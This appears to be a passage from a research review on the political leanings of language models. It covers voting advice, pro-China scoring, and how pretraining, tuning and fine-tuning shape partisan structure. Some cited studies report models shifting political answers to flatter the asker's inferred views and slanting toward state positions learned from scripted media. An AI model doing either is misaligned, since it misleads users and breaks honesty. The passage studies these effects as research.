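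A user's opinions can affect a model's answers much more than their location does. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, asked five models for voting advice on behalf of 36,300 invented Japanese voters. Changing a voter's policy positions moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, compared with at most 7 for demographic details. All five models recommended the Communist Party to voters with left-leaning positions. In this task, the recommendation depends mainly on how the model sees the parties and may reveal little about the model's own leaning.

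Even a questionnaire can contain clues about the user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six models the same political questions and changed only whether the person asking claimed to be a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican. It argues that a measured leaning partly reflects who the model infers is asking. Conversations usually contain many more such clues than a survey does. The Swedish study sent each request on its own, and the planned next step is to test what happens when a model has a user's history.

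### Positions on China

Some political differences between models have little to do with left and right. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) asked 25 models hundreds of open questions about China and scored each response from −1 to 1. A response counted as pro-China if it agreed with the Chinese government's official positions, described the government favourably or supported government authority in general.

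DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3.8 Max are at one end of the resulting ranking, and Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra are side by side at the other end. A scale based on migration and gender might well have separated Grok from OpenAI's models, as one did in Sweden. The order doesn't strictly follow nationality, since the South Korean model Solar Pro 4 ranks among the Chinese models and the Chinese model MiMo V2.6 Pro falls between Google's Gemini 4 Argon and the French Mistral Large 4. Surveys written for American or European voters have few questions that could reveal these differences.

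The scale may combine several dimensions. A model could repeat China's official position on Taiwan and still oppose censorship, but Ozerov's score adds the two together. Refusals further complicate the scale, since DeepSeek's latest model often refuses political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refuse and more often endorse official positions.

A model's position also depends on the language of the question. Most models, American as well as Chinese, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and the differences were much larger for the Chinese models. One explanation is that models treat the language as evidence of where the user is. Ozerov tested this by stating in the prompt that a company in a particular country was using the model. Naming the United States generally made Chinese models' answers less favourable to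 China.

Forcing yes-or-no answers changed the results again, sometimes substantially, and the models discussed which answer was expected in more of their written reasoning. Running Chinese models inside software for coding agents typically reduced both refusals and support for official positions. Each model therefore has a range of positions on China, and a fair comparison of two models must use the same language, format and setting for both.

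Ozerov also gave the models routine tasks that touched on politics only in passing. In some, models used official Chinese terms that imply Taiwan is part of China. OpenAI's latest image model did so too, although the task did not ask for an opinion about Taiwan.

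## Does training create the structure or inherit it?

Training could affect the structure of a model's values in two ways. It could move the model's positions, for example to the left on every issue, or it could tie issues together, so that a change in its answers on immigration also changes its answers on guns. There is good evidence that training moves positions. Only a few experiments have tested for ties directly, by training a model on some issues and questioning it on others. The model's answers on the other issues usually changed too, but unevenly.

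A chat model starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text during pretraining. Developers then tune it into an assistant. Tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce example answers, and continues with preference optimisation, which makes the kinds of answers that raters prefer more likely.

### Three models before and after tuning

Aldahoul and colleagues asked the base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B the policy questions from the 2022 and 2024 voter surveys. They asked each version every question ten times, reversing the two options half the time, and kept the most common answer.

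In all three families, the tuned versions scored further left than the base versions on both surveys. On the 2022 scale, where strong Democrats average −3.06, the tuned versions scored about −2.75. The base versions of Falcon and Qwen were within about a point of voters who lean towards neither party, while Llama's was already at −1.73. The 2022 shift was 3.4 points for Qwen, 2.9 for Falcon and 1.0 for Llama.

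Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that tuning creates or greatly amplifies the models' partisan leaning. They also suggest, more tentatively, that it makes the models' positions more coherent, because the variance of the models' answers fell to about the level found among strong partisans.

But that variance necessarily falls when a model's average answer moves away from the centre. A model that answered each question independently, with an 80% chance of giving the liberal answer, would have a variance of about 0.64, which is within the tuned versions' range of 0.57 to 0.67. The comparison therefore shows that tuning shifted the models' average answers, but not that it made their answers on different issues more connected.

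Three families are also a small sample. Base models continue text instead of answering questions, so their central scores may partly reflect guesswork. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a fourth family, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose whichever option came first. The other base models mostly gave the same answer when the options were swapped, which rules out always choosing the first option but not a tendency to answer "support". If "support" is the liberal answer to about half the questions, a model that always answers "support" will score near the centre in either order.

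### Partisan structure beneath balanced text

In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam compares the internals of the base and tuned versions of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, some political and some not. The base model often took a side, but not always the same one. It wrote that Medicare for All would be "a disaster" and that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The tuned model described the policy or listed arguments for and against.

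Tam first scored the activations for each prompt along *The Amplifying Mirror*'s partisan direction, which came from tweets by members of Congress. The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 and the tuned model's from −0.01 to 0.39, and the standard deviation fell from 0.235 to 0.07. However, Tam had fitted the direction only to the tuned model, and warns that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship.

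Tam then used a sparse autoencoder, as in the earlier study, to break the activations down into features. Tam read the tweets that activated the most partisan features and picked out five with recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or advocacy on abortion and guns. These five were occasionally active in the base model but inactive on all 84 prompts in the tuned model. The tuned model used 244 different features across the prompts, compared with 706 in the base model.

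A policy feature reported as inactive could have been present but weak, because this autoencoder keeps the 64 strongest features and sets all the others to zero. The tuned model's replies also look like answers to a message rather than continuations of a sentence, so its prompts may have been in a chat format. If they were, the same formatting may have preceded every reading, which would make the activations more alike whatever the topic.

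Finally, Tam steered both models by adding one feature at a time to their activations while they completed 12 prompts. When steered strongly along the anti-Biden feature, the base model called the federal government's diversity programmes "a joke", while the tuned model still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that tuning leaves the partisan structure intact but stops it from affecting the text the model writes.

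"Severs" is too strong, because in Tam's earlier experiments the same tuned model did write partisan text when steered along the whole partisan direction. At equal strength, steering along the whole direction changes the partisan score by 12.0, compared with only 1.46 for the anti-Biden feature. The single features may have been too weak to change what the tuned model writes. Tam also points out that steering shifted the scores equally in both models, but the shift is computed from the two directions alone, so it would be the same in any network.

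The firmer conclusion is that a model can write balanced text by default and still contain a partisan direction that a strong enough push will activate. It is less certain that the model inherited this direction from the base model, because testing that would require a probe trained on the base model. The base model's text did change in the expected way when Tam pushed it along the policy features, which suggests that the features mean something similar in both models.

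None of this conflicts with the survey results. Aldahoul and colleagues made models choose between two answers, so their results describe the positions a model takes when forced to choose. Tam let models write freely, and the probe describes distinctions the network can make, whether or not they appear in the text.

### What the training text contributes

If base models already have political leanings, these probably come from the text they learn from. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training data of three model families and used other language models to label their political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 in the pretraining data and 4.5 to 6.3 in the tuning data.

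The next test used 239 policy statements, each with 72 combinations of wording and instruction. Some wordings reversed the statement's meaning, so a habit of agreeing would largely cancel out. One model family, OLMo 3, was tested at several stages of training. Its base version already leaned the same way on the issues as its tuned versions, but less strongly.

This result weakens the claim that tuning is the main source of the leaning. A survey that asks each question in only one wording can easily miss a faint leaning that emerges from thousands of answers. So tuning may have strengthened a leaning that was already there, at least in OLMo 3.

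Across eight policy issues, the positions in the training text and the positions of the models trained on it had an average correlation of 0.88. That sounds as if models copy the text issue by issue, but a shared lean could produce almost the same figure. Four of the eight issues are left-wing policies, such as expanded welfare, and four are right-wing ones, such as restrictive migration. Suppose the text and a model both lean left on every issue, with an average strength of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, but the text leans hardest on different issues from the model. Both sets of scores are positive for the four left-wing policies and negative for the four right-wing ones, so they still correlate at about

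0.5² / (0.5² + 0.2²) = 0.25 / 0.29 = 0.86

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, provide causal evidence by changing the training text. They gave Llama 2 13B extra pretraining on Chinese news articles that the government had scripted, followed by ordinary tuning in English. After 6,400 articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions more favourably than the original model did almost 80% of the time. Unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a smaller effect, as did a random sample of Chinese web text.

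Such material is common in real training data. In the Chinese part of a large open dataset, 1.64% of documents shared long passages with state-coordinated media, and the share was 24% among documents mentioning certain political leaders or institutions. Waight and colleagues also tested commercial models on 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. The less free a country's media, the more the models' answers favoured its government in the local language compared with English. This result is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect from the pretraining experiment.

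The experiment shows that text can move a model's position on one subject, but it doesn't test whether the model's positions on other subjects move too. The closest evidence is that several commercial models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when answering in Chinese, but showed no clear shift on Britain or the United States. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models link the three governments, since Chinese media may cover Russia and North Korea favourably too.

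### Training on one issue and testing another

The most direct test is to train a model on one issue and question it about others. If the issues are fully separate, its answers on the others should not change. If one axis controls all of them, those answers should shift almost as much as its answers on the trained issue.

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 left-wing or right-wing answers on one of six topics, after removing questions that touched on the other five. The models' answers on most of the other topics shifted in the same direction. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on only 100 left-wing answers about gender and sexuality moved its score on immigration from roughly neutral to about −0.7, on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right).

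The study's design makes such spillover between topics likely. GPT-4 wrote the training answers, with instructions to convey the principles and values typical of the left or the right. The test prompt then asked for a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology". A model could learn a general partisan voice from the training answers and use it when given that prompt, even if its positions on gender and immigration were otherwise unconnected. The models also moved towards the libertarian left or the authoritarian right on the Political Compass, so the effect extended beyond the original questions.

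Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, used the same training data to look for the mechanism in four small models. For each topic, they compared the activations of a left-trained and a right-trained copy. About 4.35% of neurons differed strongly on all six topics (general neurons), and about 0.65% only on particular topics (topic-specific neurons). Copying the general neurons' activations from a right-trained model into the original moved its answers to the right on every topic. Copying the topic-specific neurons' activations mainly moved answers on the corresponding topic. But freezing the general neurons during training reduced spillover to other topics by only about 20% on average, so most of it must have happened some other way.

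Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used less obviously partisan data and better controls. They fine-tuned separate versions of GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers, written in dry academic prose. The right-trained version moved to the right on subjects such as criminal justice, the environment and culture, and the left-trained version moved about as far to the left. Answers to non-political questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. The pattern persisted when the models chose between two fixed options, so it can't be explained by a language model judge misreading the answers.

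The effect was much smaller in some conditions. On an outside set of survey questions, the original model's partisan score of 0.05 fell to 0.01 after right-wing training and rose to 0.07 after left-wing training. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-trained model still showed a clear shift in all ten categories they tested, but the right-trained model showed one in only two. Part of the effect is word association, since right-trained models also became more likely to turn right at a fork in the road.

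Comparing a left-trained copy of a model with a right-trained copy gives better evidence than comparing either with the original, because fine-tuning on almost anything can change a model's answers. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5 32B to favour teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states, expecting the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both changed considerably, but in much the same way, becoming more supportive of both gun rights and abortion. In Graham and colleagues' experiment, even training on balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right.

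In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback based on real survey answers. One model in each pair received feedback from an audience that was 90% Democrats, and the other from an audience that was 90% Republicans. The questions and candidate answers were the same for both models. In the cross-issue test, they removed one of four policy areas from the training data and then questioned the models only on that area. They repeated each test with five training runs and two prompt formats, and the prompts didn't mention ideology.

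When one policy area was left out of training, Qwen2.5 1.5B still showed about two-thirds of the partisan gap on that area in one format and over four-fifths in the other, compared with models trained on all four areas. That is close to what a single axis predicts, especially since leaving out an area also reduces the training data. For Mistral 7B, the gap carried over reliably only to economics and welfare, and for GPT-OSS 20B its direction varied with the policy area and the prompt. Törnberg and colleagues suggest that each model has its own associations between issues instead of a single ideological dimension.

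Some of this unevenness could be noise, since the test had only eight questions on foreign policy. Qwen's positive result could also partly reflect a shallow habit, such as preferring answers that call something a serious problem, if one party's supporters choose such answers more often on every subject. Each model had also learned from three policy areas before being tested on the fourth, which is easier than generalizing from one issue to all the others.

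These experiments are evidence against the idea that models treat issues as fully separate, but they don't establish a single axis. They all rely on American ideas of left and right, and their training data contained American combinations of views, either in the reasoning behind the answers or in the mix of issues. Part of the connection between issues may therefore come from the experiments themselves.

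### Why tuning might make answers more coherent

Coherence may come from the people who rate answers. If raters who prefer liberal answers on immigration also prefer them on guns, preference optimisation will reward both together. The connections between issues should then appear during preference optimisation and reflect the raters' society. Austrian raters, whose economic and social views tend to run in opposite directions, should produce a different structure from American raters.

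Törnberg and colleagues show that feedback from a lopsided audience can make models' positions diverge. In a single run with a very small model, replacing separate audiences with a shared one cut the share of questions on which the paired models disagreed from 31.9% to 3.8%. But ordinary preference data may have little effect. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' positions through tuning and found that supervised fine-tuning set them. Preference optimisation on two widely used datasets then changed those positions very little with any of the three methods tested.

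Another explanation is that tuning selects a single character. A base model has learned to imitate millions of writers, many of whom hold fairly consistent views. If it answers each question as a different writer, its answers will look inconsistent even though it has learned which views go together. Tuning makes it answer every question as the same assistant, so its answers show the connections between views that were already in the text.

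On this account, coherence should appear during supervised fine-tuning, as *Value Drifts* suggests. Training on apparently non-political material should change a model's political answers if the material suggests a type of person, and the new answers should resemble that person's views even where those don't fit the left–right axis. Graham and colleagues found several signs of this. Training on economics answers had less effect when they were written in the usual tone of a chat assistant than when the same content was written in academic prose. A model trained on a snobbish appreciation of classical music moved right on transgender issues but left on the environment. Terry's results with sports teams fit this account less well, though a list of team names may reveal too little about a person to suggest their politics.

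The character account also predicts that base models are more coherent than they look. Researchers could test this by giving a base model a respondent's liberal answers on five issues and checking whether it gives a liberal answer on a sixth.

Tuning might instead make models more decisive, because it rewards clear and steady answers on every subject. A weak leaning on each issue would then become a firm one, as in OLMo 3. A model whose base version leaned left on spending and right on guns would hold both positions more firmly, so its views would stay mixed. This fits the tuned models that still combine liberal answers on spending with conservative ones on guns, but this explanation doesn't account for why training on economics changes answers about crime.

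A libertarian training set could separate some of these possibilities. Suppose researchers trained a model to oppose taxes and support abortion rights, then asked it about gun control. If the model has a single left–right axis, the two lessons would roughly cancel and its answer would hardly change. If it infers a libertarian character from the training, its answer should shift toward opposing gun control. If training only makes it more decisive, its existing view on guns should become stronger.
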